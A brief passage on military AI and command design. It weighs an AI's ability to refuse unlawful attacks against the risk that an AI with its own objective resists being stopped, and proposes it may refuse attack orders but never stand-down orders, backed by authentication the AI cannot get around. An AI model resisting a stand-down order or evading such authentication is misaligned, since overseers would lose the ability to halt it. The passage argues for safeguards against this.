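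An AI system that can refuse an unlawful attack protects people from a bad commander or a mistaken order, but if it has an objective of its own, it might also use that freedom to resist people trying to stop it. A sensible rule would let it refuse an order to attack but never an order to stand down. An enemy would then have a strong reason to forge orders to stand down, so the rule would depend on authentication that neither the enemy nor the AI system could get around.
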